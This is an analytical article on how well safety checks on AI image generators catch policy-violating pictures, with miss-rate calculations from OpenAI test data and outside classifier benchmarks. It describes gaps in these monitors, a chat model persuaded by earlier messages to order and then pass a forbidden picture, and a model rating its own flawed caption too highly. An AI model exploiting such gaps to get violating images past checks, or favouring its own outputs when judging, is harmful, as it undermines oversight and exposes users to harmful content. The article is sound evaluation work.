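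Asking the reviewer about specific details is a more promising way to improve a safety check than telling it that every picture contains a violation, which would probably make it find violations in harmless pictures. The same researchers used another model, Qwen3-VL, to compare two pictures for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only one of which was right. Both pictures got an overall score of 0.848, but when the researchers asked whether the tree partially hid the bench, the probability of "Yes" was 0.592 for the wrong picture and 0.914 for the right one. For a safety check, this suggests asking "Is there a readable home address in the picture?" instead of "Is this picture acceptable?"

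Huang and colleagues also trained BAGEL to find and correct its own mistakes, with rewards based on such questions. If a correction didn't improve the picture, the model got the lowest reward in its group, so that it wouldn't learn to make pointless changes. With corrections, the trained model scored 83.9% on a test of how well image models follow instructions, 5.8 points higher than the original BAGEL.

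A model may also score its own work too highly. In an example from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), DeepSeek-VL2 wrote a caption that mistook a bow for a blowgun. Most other models scored this caption lower than usual, but DeepSeek-VL2 gave it 0.940, well above its average. The example is about captions, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

*Modal Aphasia* examines whether unified models can describe images from memory, and warns that a model that doesn't understand the images it generates might produce harmful ones by accident. Reviewing the finished picture is easier than describing it from memory, so a review may catch some of these accidents. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that safety in one output format, text or images, doesn't guarantee safety in the other. GPT-5, one of the two most extreme cases, gave unsafe results for 8.1% of harmful requests when the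 output was text and 33% when it was an image.

All these systems check whether the picture matches the request, not whether it violates policy. Take the prompt "sleeping horse in ketchup" from the public contest. If the result looks like a dead horse in blood, it passes a fidelity check because the horse's eyes are closed and there is plenty of red. If the first picture is harmless, with a horse dozing next to a ketchup bottle, the critic's feedback may be to put more ketchup on the horse, and that correction could turn an acceptable picture into one that violates policy.

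When a chat model reviews a picture it ordered, the user's earlier messages are still in its context. If those messages persuaded it to order a forbidden picture, they can also affect its review, even if developers have added the policy to its instructions. A separate model can review the picture with only the picture and the policy in its context. But it can make the same mistakes if it also receives the misleading conversation, or if its developers trained it on similar data and it has the same gaps.

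### What "double-checking" means in Images 2.0

According to MacRumors, Images 2.0 can double-check its output, search the web and make up to eight pictures from one prompt. OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safeguards, doesn't mention this double-check. It says that thinking mode adds reasoning and tools to improve the final image. The double-check may therefore look for things like a misspelled dish on a menu, and we can't assume that it applies the content policy.

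In OpenAI's test with adversarial prompts, thinking mode produced fewer violating pictures than standard mode, 6.7% compared with 22.0%. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, which the model does before there is a picture to inspect. In both modes, the separate safety reasoning model checks the result.

### Delay and cost

Unlike a small classifier, a vision reviewer has to process the policy as well as the picture, then run another round of computation for each token it writes. PolicyShiftGuard usually writes its verdict in five tokens or fewer, so it takes only 0.16 seconds. Qwen took about 110 times as long with reasoning as without it.

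Model size also affects speed. One of the small classifiers from *InGuard* has an encoder with about 28 million parameters, while ShieldGemma 2 has more than 140 times as many. But a vision reviewer can still be fast. LlavaGuard's smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, a common data center chip, and its recall of 86.7% is about five points below the larger version's.

A user would hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but 13 seconds could double the wait for a picture. The delay also becomes more noticeable as image models get faster. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that it has cut generation time by up to 50%. If that means 10 seconds instead of 20, a 3-second review goes from 13% of the total wait to 23%.

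If each machine handled one review at a time, a provider checking 4 billion images a week at Qwen's speed would need about 780 machines running constantly if the model didn't reason, and about 87,000 if it did. Real systems process many images at once and would need fewer machines, but the ratio gives an idea of how much more computing reasoning takes.

Checking more policies can take more computation. ShieldGemma 2 checks one policy per request, so ten policies take ten requests. The picture comes before the policy in each request, so software can process the picture once and reuse the result, which *ShieldGemma 2* recommends. Correcting pictures takes much more computation than reviewing them, because every round needs another call to an image model.

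A provider can save money by running a small classifier on every picture and sending only those with borderline scores to the reviewer. If 5% of the pictures go to a reviewer that takes 13 seconds, review adds an average of only 0.65 seconds per picture. But the classifier is the only check on the other 95%. A diagram for making a toxin would get a score near zero from a nudity classifier, so pictures with a lot of text should go to the reviewer whatever their score.

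## Calculating how many violating images get through

In April 2026, OpenAI tested the checks around ChatGPT Images 2.0. In standard mode, the vision reviewer missed 12.7% of the violating images, but a check on the prompt would have stopped most of these, leaving 3.9% that got past both. In thinking mode, 12.5% got past both. These percentages can be calculated from the counts OpenAI published. OpenAI published less about its later image models, and a similar calculation for them gives a number that is easy to misread.

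### The April 2026 test

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. For the standard mode, which OpenAI also calls instant mode, the test worked like this:

1. The image model drew a picture for each prompt.
2. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus decided whether the picture violated the policy. It did in 685 cases.
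3. For each of the 685, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check would have caught it and, separately, whether the image check would have.

In the real product, a request that the prompt check blocks never produces an image, so nobody can tell whether the image check would have caught it. The test avoids this problem because it ran both checks on every case.

OpenAI reports how many cases each check caught and how many only the prompt check caught. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction. For example, the prompt check caught 529 cases in standard mode, and the image check missed 60 of those, so both checks caught the other 469.

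| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both checks caught it | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image check caught it | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught it | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught it | 27 | 58 |

The miss rates for standard mode are:

- image check: (60 + 27) / 685 = 12.7%
- prompt check: (129 + 27) / 685 = 22.8%
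- both together: 27 / 685 = 3.9%

For thinking mode, the same calculation gives 23.1%, 52.2% and 12.5%.

So the image check was better than the prompt check in both modes. But the prompt check was still worth having, because it caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image check missed in standard mode, and 49 of the 107 missed in thinking mode.

### Why the miss rate tripled but the share of bad images didn't

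The formula for the share of all images that end badly gives:

- standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%
- thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating images per prompt, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of them, so about the same number got through. OpenAI's summary figure, the share of images with a safe outcome, is 99.1% for one mode and 99.2% for the other, which doesn't reveal either change.

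OpenAI attributes the drop in violating images to the model's training to turn harmful requests into safe ones. It doesn't explain why the remaining images were harder to catch. My best guess is a selection effect, since the requests a model easily recognises as harmful are probably also the ones a check easily recognises.

 The prompt check's results fit this: its recall fell from 77% to 48%, while the image check's fell only from 87% to 77%.

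It helps to scale the thinking mode results down to the same number of images:

| For every 3,112 images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 685 | 208 |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 | 182 |
| Got through | 27 | 26 |

Thinking mode avoided about 477 violating images, but the checks would have caught nearly all of them anyway. The training is still useful, for example if a check stops working, but in this test it hardly changed how many violating images got through.

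The miss rate was apparently higher because the cases were harder, not because the checks got worse. OpenAI describes the same safety stack for both modes. A developer who moves a check to a new image model should therefore measure its miss rate again.

### Which images to divide by

There are two reasonable ways to calculate the image check's miss rate in standard mode. It missed 87 of all 685 violating images, or 12.7%. But in the product, the image check receives only images whose requests passed the prompt check. It missed 27 of the 156 violating images in that group, or 17.3%.

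The 12.7% is better for comparing two image checks, because it doesn't depend on which prompt check runs first. The 17.3% is better for predicting how the image check will perform in this particular safety stack. Only the 3.9% measures the share of violating images that users would get.

The test gives no false-positive rate. The grader found 2,427 of the standard mode images acceptable, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the checks would have blocked.

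### Testing whether the checks fail independently

If a provider publishes only the separate miss rates, it is tempting to multiply them. This works only if the checks fail independently, meaning that the image check is no more likely to miss a violation when the prompt check has missed it too. For standard mode, independence predicts

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

joint misses. The actual number was 27, about a third more.

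This could still be chance. If the checks were independent, the number of joint misses would vary with a standard deviation of

√(87 × 598 × 156 × 529 / (685² × 684)) ≈ 3.7,

where 598 and 529 are the numbers of images that the two checks caught. The result is almost two standard deviations above the prediction, and a gap that large, in either direction, comes up about one time in twenty. So there is some evidence that the checks tend to miss the same images, but it isn't strong.

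If misses in thinking mode were independent, we would expect about 56 joint misses, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The actual number was 58, so there is no sign of dependence.

The same comparison is possible without a standard deviation. In standard mode, the image check missed 17.3% of the images that the prompt check had missed and 11.3% of those it had caught. In thinking mode, it missed 24.0% and 22.1%, respectively.

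Two checks can miss the same images without sharing a flaw, simply because some kinds of content are harder for both. Take 500 sexual images and 100 diagrams for making a toxin, and suppose that each check misses 4% of the sexual images and 40% of the diagrams. Each check then misses 60 of the 600 images, and independence predicts 6 joint misses. Even if the checks fail independently within each group, the expected number is

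500 × 4% × 4% + 100 × 40% × 40% = 16.8.

A provider with this problem should improve its checks for violating diagrams. Adding a third check that also detects nudity well but diagrams poorly would help very little.

Without a count of the violating images that both checks missed, an outsider can't work out the combined miss rate. Separate miss rates of 12.7% and 22.8% are compatible with a combined rate anywhere from 0% to 12.7%.

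### The September 2026 test of Images 2.5

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. It sorted the result of every adversarial prompt into one of three groups: a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that the checks would have let through, which OpenAI calls "presented". The last column below, which is not from OpenAI, is the number of presented images divided by the total number of blocks and presented images.

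| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Shown / (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |

The last column reflects the whole safety stack, so it isn't the miss rate of the image check alone. OpenAI counts a result as blocked when the safety stack blocked the prompt and the user got no image. Some of the stack's checks run before the image model starts, so some of the blocked requests may never have become images.

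This matters in two ways. Suppose Sunburst had 716 results that were blocked or unsafe, 34 of them shown:

- If the prompt check stopped 500 of the requests, the image check had to judge only 216 images. It missed 34 of those, or 15.7%.
- If 116 of the blocked requests would have led to acceptable images, there were really only 600 violations. The miss rate of the whole stack would then be 5.7% instead of 4.7%.

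The 500 and the 116 are invented, but nothing in the published table rules them out.

### Working out the missing counts

OpenAI gives percentages for each policy area but not the number of prompts, though the percentages are precise enough to work it out. For sexual content, the shares of unsafe images shown are 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%. The smallest number of prompts that fits all the figures for sexual content is 193, which makes those shares one, two and four unsafe images.

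The table gives the smallest counts that fit in each area, as unsafe images shown out of all results that were blocked or shown:

| Policy area | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1 of 173 (0.6%) | 2 of 165 (1.2%) | 4 of 173 (2.3%) |
| Hate | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 2 of 96 (2.1%) |
| Violence or gore | 3 of 79 (3.8%) | 9 of 66 (13.6%) | 9 of 86 (10.5%) |
| Extremism | 0 of 6 (0%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 1 of 9 (11.1%) |
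| Self-harm | 3 of 62 (4.8%) | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 4 of 63 (6.3%) |
| Political | 1 of 27 (3.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| Abuse | 2 of 32 (6.3%) | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 3 of 29 (10.3%) |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 8 of 31 (25.8%) | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |
| Other, such as religious figures | 15 of 233 (6.4%) | 14 of 202 (6.9%) | 19 of 253 (7.5%) |

The rates behind the average vary widely by category. With Sunburst, the stack let through 0.6% of the unsafe results for sexual content and 21.9% for wrongdoing. Wrongdoing could be much harder to catch because it may depend on what a text explains or what someone plans to do with the image, while nudity is usually visible in the picture.

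The size of this difference depends on the denominator. As a share of all prompts, unsafe images about wrongdoing were 5.5 times as common as unsafe sexual images (2.86% against 0.52%). As a share of only the results that were either blocked or unsafe and shown, they were about 38 times as common. Most wrongdoing prompts led to a safe image, which keeps the first figure low even though the checks did badly on the rest.

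### Why Images 2.0 has two different scores

Images 2.0 had a combined miss rate of 3.9% in the April test and about 6.6% in the September calculation. The higher September figure does not mean that its checks got worse.

OpenAI probably used the same prompts in September as in April, since September's overall percentages fit a total of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. The prompts may therefore not be the reason for the difference. With that total, 51 unsafe images from Images 2.0 would have been shown, compared with 27 in April. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

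But other things may have changed:

- **The denominator.** In April, OpenAI divided by images that a grader had found to be violating. The September figure divides by blocked and shown results, and some of the blocked ones may never have had an image to grade.
- **The grader.** A stricter grader would count more of the images that got through as unsafe. OpenAI describes the consensus of ten judgements only for April.
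- **The checks.** OpenAI limits its September findings to the versions of the models and safeguards that it tested, and it may have changed the safeguards since April.

The different denominator can't be the whole explanation. If it added only blocked requests, it would have lowered the rate, not raised it.

Comparisons within the September test are safer because all three models got the same prompts. Comparing its results with those for Images 2.6, from November 2026, requires the same caution. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI tested Images 2.6 with 3,077 prompts, and unsafe images got through for 1.72% of them with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare. These rates are higher than those for Images 2.5 in September, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference when it compared the two generations in the November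 test.

The prompts in the nine policy areas above also add up to 3,077, which suggests that the recovered counts are right. The reported November figures don't include the share of blocked requests, so even the rough calculation isn't possible with them.

### How much could be chance

Even a perfectly graded test gives a slightly different miss rate each time, because the image model draws different pictures. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. The textbook formula breaks down when there are very few misses, so these intervals use Wilson's:

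(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the miss rate, n is the number of violating images and z is 1.96.

| | Misses | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check, standard mode | 87 of 685 | 12.7% | 10.4% to 15.4% |
| Both checks, standard mode | 27 of 685 | 3.9% | 2.7% to 5.7% |
| Image check, thinking mode | 107 of 464 | 23.1% | 19.5% to 27.1% |
| Both checks, thinking mode | 58 of 464 | 12.5% | 9.8% to 15.8% |
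| Sunburst 2.5, sexual | 1 of 173 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.2% |
| Sunburst 2.5, wrongdoing | 7 of 32 | 21.9% | 11% to 39% |
| Sunburst 2.5, extremism | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |

The difference between the two modes is much too large to be due to chance, and so is the difference between sexual content and wrongdoing. The perfect score for extremism means very little because it is based on six blocked results.

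OpenAI compared the September models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. No difference in the number of unsafe images shown was statistically significant, but there were often too few of these images for any difference to reach significance. For sexual content, the number fell from four with Images 2.0 to one with Sunburst, and the smallest p-value that such a change can produce is 0.25, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Sunburst may well be safer for sexual content, even though the test could not show it.

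The recall estimate is also uncertain because OpenAI reused prompts. Thinking mode produced so few violating images in the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall more accurately. Two images from the same prompt often look alike, and a check that misses one will probably miss the other, so the second image adds less information than one from a new prompt would.

In an extreme case, the 464 violating images would consist of 232 pairs, and the checks would always catch or miss both images in a pair. The interval for the combined miss rate would then widen from 9.8–15.8% to 8.8–17.4%, which is still far above the rate for standard mode. A researcher with the raw data could calculate the proper interval by resampling whole prompts instead of single images.

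The total of 6,944 images is also 720 more than two full runs would produce, so some prompts probably count more often than others. If those were the prompts that had led to violations before, the 6.7% figure would be too high.

### When the grader is wrong

Asking the grader ten times removes most random mistakes. If each judgement had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, six or more of the ten would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. But the judgements aren't independent, because the same grader is judging the same picture. If it doesn't recognise a hate symbol the first time, it probably won't the tenth time either.

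Errors matter most when the grader and the image check make the same ones. If neither recognises the symbol, the image reaches the user but doesn't count as a miss, because the grader has labelled it acceptable. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its grader and image check come from the same model or learned from similar data.

A small number of such errors can have a large effect. If just 1% of the 2,427 images that the grader accepted in standard mode were really violating, and both checks let them through, there would be 24 more misses:

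(27 + 24) / (685 + 24) = 7.2%

instead of 3.9%. The grader can also be too strict. If 10 of the 27 missed images were actually acceptable, the miss rate would be 17 / 675 = 2.5%.

People can check the grader by inspecting images it accepted, but they need to inspect many. If they find no violations in a random sample of 300, the true share of violations among accepted images could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, enough to almost double the miss rate. Checking only the images the grader flagged would never reveal the violations it missed.

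Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic also recommends testing AI graders against human experts and publishing the statistical uncertainty. For image checks, the experts should include people who know the difficult categories, such as the bioweapons expert who assessed OpenAI's infographics.

### From adversarial prompts to ordinary use

The 0.9% from the April test doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the prompts were adversarial. The miss rate might seem safer to carry over, but it depends on which kinds of images violate the policy. With Sunburst's September rates for sexual content and wrongdoing, a mix of 90% sexual images and 10% wrongdoing gives a combined rate of

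0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 21.9% ≈ 2.7%.

With the proportions reversed, it is about 20%.

An innocent prompt, like the one for the picnic, can accidentally produce a violating image, and only the image check can stop it. The 3.9% is too optimistic for these cases, because the prompt check's catches lowered it. The 17.3% that the image check missed after a prompt had passed is a closer comparison, although those prompts were adversarial too.

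A provider could measure ordinary use more directly by replaying real requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI did this for text, with about 1.3 million anonymised conversations. The researchers cut off each conversation at a certain point and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour that became clearly more or less common between models, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is close to chance.

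Fixed tests still have some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another of the company's studies, in which models that did better on a test also tended to do better in production. Both studies looked at how language models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about image checks.

Replaying image requests would also require generating many images, because violations are rare. If one ordinary image in 10,000 violated the policy, a provider would need almost 7 million images to find as many violations as the April test did with 3,112. It could generate fewer by replaying a larger share of the requests that seem risky and weighting the results to match ordinary use.

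### The counts a provider should publish

Eight counts are enough to calculate the miss rate and false-positive rate of each check and of both together. For standard mode, OpenAI has published enough to work out four of them:

| | Violating images | Acceptable images |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks flagged it | 469 | Not published |
| Only the image check flagged it | 129 | Not published |
| Only the prompt check flagged it | 60 | Not published |
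| Neither flagged it | 27 | Not published |
| Total | 685 | 2,427 |

To get these numbers, the provider has to let the image model finish every picture in the test, even when the prompt check would have stopped it. An outsider also needs some information to interpret them:

- **Prompts and repeats.** The provider should give the number of different prompts, how many images each one produced, and how it chose the prompts it repeated.
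- **Requests without an image.** If a check did stop some requests before the image model ran, they need a separate count.
- **Policy areas.** The eight counts should be available for each area, because an average can hide a miss rate of 20%.
- **Grader errors.** People should label random samples of the images that the grader accepted and of those it rejected. The provider should publish the size of each sample and the number of mistakes.
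- **Animations.** Arab48 reports that OpenAI finds violations in animated GIFs hard to detect, because they can come from the movement even if every frame is acceptable. A test should count each GIF as one result and report GIFs separately from still images.
- **Versions.** The provider should name the versions and thresholds of the checks, so that outsiders can tell whether two tests are comparable.
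- **Groups of people.** A check can work worse for some people than for others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, discuss an OpenAI classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its recall was 61.3% for images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. Outsiders know about this gap only because OpenAI published the results for each group, which other developers of such classifiers don't do.

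## Testing image classifiers on independent data

OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text and images for developers, missed 70% of the sexual images and 31% of the violent ones in an October 2026 test in which people had labelled every image (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, 2026). Outside tests are useful because providers mostly test their own classifiers, often with their own graders. But the results depend heavily on the policy, the pictures and the people who label them. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, an engineer at the security company White Circle, complains in Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) that safety tests of image generators have no agreed minimum standards. Readers therefore have to check these choices for each test.

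### How to run an outside test

The testers should write the policy before anyone looks at a picture, and it has to settle the borderline cases. Giakoumoglou and colleagues rated images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme in each of five categories. For sexual content, a suggestive pose without nudity is mild, partial nudity is moderate, and fully explicit content is extreme. For hate speech, they also distinguish documenting a hateful incident from promoting it. Assigning levels takes more work than answering yes or no, but it lets readers apply a stricter or looser policy to the same labels later.

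Test pictures should come from the kinds of image model whose output the classifier will check, and many of them should be acceptable. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used five open image models and six kinds of prompt, one for each category plus ordinary news captions. People labelled 50 pictures for each combination of model and prompt type, 1,500 in total. Testers shouldn't choose the pictures with the classifier they are testing, because if they keep only pictures that it flagged, the test can't show which unsafe pictures it misses.

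The people who label the pictures should work independently and without seeing the classifier's results. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues had two people label each picture and brought in a third when the two disagreed. Giakoumoglou and colleagues collected at least four votes per picture and averaged them.

Next, the testers measure how well the people agree. A simple percentage can be misleading, because two people who call almost everything acceptable will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often use kappa:

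κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people look at 100 pictures. Each flags ten, but only five of those are the same pictures. They still agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Perfect agreement would be 1.

In the October test, kappa was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. One picture that divided the labellers shows a rally with UK flags. Some people might think the scene implies hostility toward outsiders, though the flags themselves aren't hateful. All eight labellers were of Greek cultural background, and a British group might have judged the rally differently.

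A classifier that misses the rally makes a much less serious error than one that misses a burning cross. Testers should publish results both with and without the pictures people disagreed about.

The final report should give the miss rate and false-positive rate for each category, with the threshold and number of pictures behind each rate. It should also explain how the testers counted unusual answers. Qu and colleagues counted a refusal to answer by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that reads images, as a verdict of "unsafe". This is reasonable if the product would block the picture after a refusal, but it lets a model catch violations just by refusing often.

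### Miss rates by category

Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the Moderation API, Amazon's image analysis service Rekognition, and Google's ShieldGemma 2, all at a threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rates can be calculated from the recall and precision they report. For example, Rekognition caught 130 of the 184 sexual images with a precision of 64.7%, so it must have flagged about 201 images in total. The other 71 were among the 1,316 images without sexual content, a false-positive rate of 5%.

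| Category (violating images) | OpenAI, missed | OpenAI, wrongly flagged | Rekognition, missed | Rekognition, wrongly flagged | ShieldGemma 2, missed | ShieldGemma 2, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (184) | 70% | 0.1% | 29% | 5% | 80% | 25% |
| Violence or gore (516) | 31% | 3% | 37% | 2% | 63% | 13% |
| Self-harm (94) | 85% | 0.1% | 35% | 20% | 41% | 38% |
| Hate speech (234) | 96% | 22% | 93% | 0% | 44% | 36% |
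| Stereotypes (183) | 92% | 21% | 100% | 1% | 68% | 40% |

None of the three classifiers would work well as the only check, even for violence, where the best one missed almost a third of the images.

The last two rows need some caution because OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma 2 have no category for hateful or stereotypical images, so the researchers used the highest score from the categories they do have. The high miss rates show a gap in what these tools cover and aren't evidence that they do their intended job badly, but a developer who relies on them is still unprotected against such images.

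The false-positive rates can also look worse than they are, because the researchers calculated them separately for each category. If a check flags a bloody fight for self-harm, this counts as a mistake even if the provider would want to block the picture for violence. The published percentages imply that Rekognition flagged about 349 images for violence and about 349 for self-harm, probably the same ones. People judged 327 of the images flagged for violence to be violent. In a product that forbids both, nearly all of these blocks would be correct, and the 20% false-positive rate in the table would greatly overstate the share of acceptable pictures that are blocked.

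Some of the misses come from the threshold. For self-harm, the Moderation API had an AUC of 95%, so it almost always gave a picture of self-harm a higher score than a picture without it. It missed 85% of the self-harm pictures because they scored below the threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three tools had an AUC between 46% and 49%, about the same as random scores, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

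A tool's miss rate also depends on which images the policy prohibits. The table counts mild images as violating. When the researchers counted them as acceptable, the Moderation API's miss rate for sexual content fell from 70% to 56% and Rekognition's fell from 29% to 19%, although the tools' outputs were the same. About 60 of the sexual images were mild. Rekognition flagged 29 of them and the Moderation API flagged one. The developer of an app for children might want those 29 blocked, while a developer who allows suggestive pictures would count them as false positives.

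ShieldGemma 2's AUC for sexual content was 50%, the same as guessing, which is suspicious because Google trained it for this category and measured a recall of about 90%. Harder pictures could explain part of the difference, but a result this poor may also mean that the researchers used a different policy text from Google's or read the model's scores differently. A developer who is considering ShieldGemma 2 should repeat the test before rejecting it.

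The test is also a limited guide to current products. The newest of the five image models dates from 2024, and a language model wrote the harmful prompts in deliberately crude words.

### Why agreement is not a miss rate

Some studies report only how often a classifier agrees with people. In March 2026, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three checkers in this way. Two people labelled 400 randomly chosen generated images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786, and discussed their disagreements until they had one label for each image. The checkers then agreed with these labels as follows:

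- **Stable Diffusion's safety checker:** 59.0%
- **The Unsafe Diffusion classifier**, which *UnsafeBench* calls MultiHeaded: 73.5%
- **OpenAI's Moderation API:** 89.2%

It would be easy to conclude that the Moderation API misses about 11% of unsafe images. But agreement combines both kinds of error:

agreement = share violating × recall + share acceptable × (1 − false-positive rate).

An agreement of 89.2% means that the Moderation API misclassified 43 of the 400 images. Suppose that 100 of the images were unsafe. The miss rate would be 43% if all the errors were misses, and zero if they were all false positives, in which case the false-positive rate would be 14%. For this comparison, the study reports neither the number of unsafe images nor the split between the two kinds of error, so the real miss rate cannot be calculated.

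In the October test, the Moderation API agreed with people about sexual content on 91% of the images but missed 70% of the violating ones. For self-harm, it agreed on 95% and missed 85%. Agreement was high because most of the 1,500 images had no such content, and the service was almost always right about those. A check that approved every image would have agreed with people about sexual content on 88% of them.

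Stable Diffusion's checker was also at a disadvantage in the March comparison because it looks only for sexual content, while the study's prompts asked for violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as well. Its 59.0% result therefore doesn't show how well it detects nudity.

Broken pictures can raise agreement as well. The researchers gave 50 complicated prompts to several image models, and 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, for example as random pixels or illegible text. The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. That label is usually right, but damaged pictures are easy to classify, so a test with many of them makes a classifier look better than it is. Qu and colleagues removed 2,786 of their 12,932 pictures because nobody could identify them as safe or unsafe.

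The March researchers needed a classifier to judge more than 80,000 images, and the agreement figures gave them a good reason to prefer the Moderation API to the other two. They also used it to judge another classifier, a nudity detector that served as a filter. For one set of prompts, the filter reduced the share of unsafe images from the model BAGEL from 47.3% to 26.7%. It therefore let through about

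26.7 / 47.3 = 56%

of the images that the Moderation API considered unsafe. This isn't the filter's true miss rate, because an unsafe image that both tools miss doesn't appear in either number.

### When classifiers disagree

In May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on 7.94 million images that they were collecting to train an image model. Other image models had generated these training images. The researchers also ran the four classifiers on 1.5 million photos from the web:

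| Classifier | Generated training images flagged | Web photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 3.38% |

The number of generated images flagged as unsafe ranges from 96,000 to about a million, depending on the classifier. People didn't label the whole collection, so the percentages can't show which classifier came closest to the true number. But they do show that Llama Guard flagged at least 11.55% of the images that LlavaGuard accepted, or at least 917,000 images. Under any single policy, one of the two classifiers must be wrong about each of these images, so together they made at least 917,000 errors.

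The classifiers follow different policies, though, so each may be partly right by its own standard. A picture of a soldier with a rifle could violate a rule against weapons but not a rule against gore. Testers comparing classifiers therefore need to label the images under the policy the product will use.

The number of unsafe images found also depends on how a tester combines the classifiers. Among the images that LlavaGuard accepted, at least one of the other three classifiers flagged 14.7%, but all three flagged the same image in only 0.09% of cases. A tester who counts an image as unsafe if any of the three flags it would find about 160 times as many unsafe images in this group as one who requires all three to agree.

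Llama Guard's high number is surprising, because Helff and colleagues had found that it caught only 0.56% of the unsafe images in their test. Different images or instructions might explain the gap. The wording of the instructions can affect results. GPT-4V's overall F1 score in *UnsafeBench* ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across three prompts. To repeat a test, others therefore need the model's name and version, the full instructions and the rule that turns its answer into a verdict.

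Disagreement between classifiers can matter less when comparing image models. Friedrich and colleagues used the four classifiers to check pictures from models they had trained on different shares of unsafe images. The classifiers gave very different rates for the same model, but all four flagged the fewest pictures as unsafe when the training data had been filtered, and more as the share of unsafe training images rose to 5%. A classifier that is too strict or too lenient can therefore still help detect a change, as long as its errors stay similar across the models.

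### From photographs to generated images

Developers trained many early image classifiers on photographs, and test sets have only gradually moved to generated images. About half of the roughly 10,000 usable images in *UnsafeBench* (2024) were generated. *SafeVision* (2025) introduced a test set called VisionHarm-C, in which 2,213 of the 2,863 images (77%) were generated. The set has 15 categories, including alcohol and ID cards, and more than 300 of its images have several labels. All the labelled images in the October 2026 test were generated.

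The change affects some categories much more than others. These are GPT-4V's F1 scores in *UnsafeBench*:

| Category | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Deception | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Political | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| All 11 categories | 0.712 | 0.707 |

The overall score hardly changed, but the scores for hate and deception fell by about half. The difference in the share of violating images between the two groups may explain some of this, since F1 also depends on that share.

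F1 scores can also hide which kind of error a classifier makes. For hateful images of both kinds, the classifier Q16 had an F1 score of 0.533, higher than GPT-4V's 0.423. But Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the others, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. A provider that mainly wants to stop hateful images might prefer GPT-4V despite its lower score. Running both would still have missed 58 hateful images, including one of a swastika tattoo.

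GPT-4V is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence of how well current reviewers perform. Test images also become outdated, because newer image models are better at small details and readable text.

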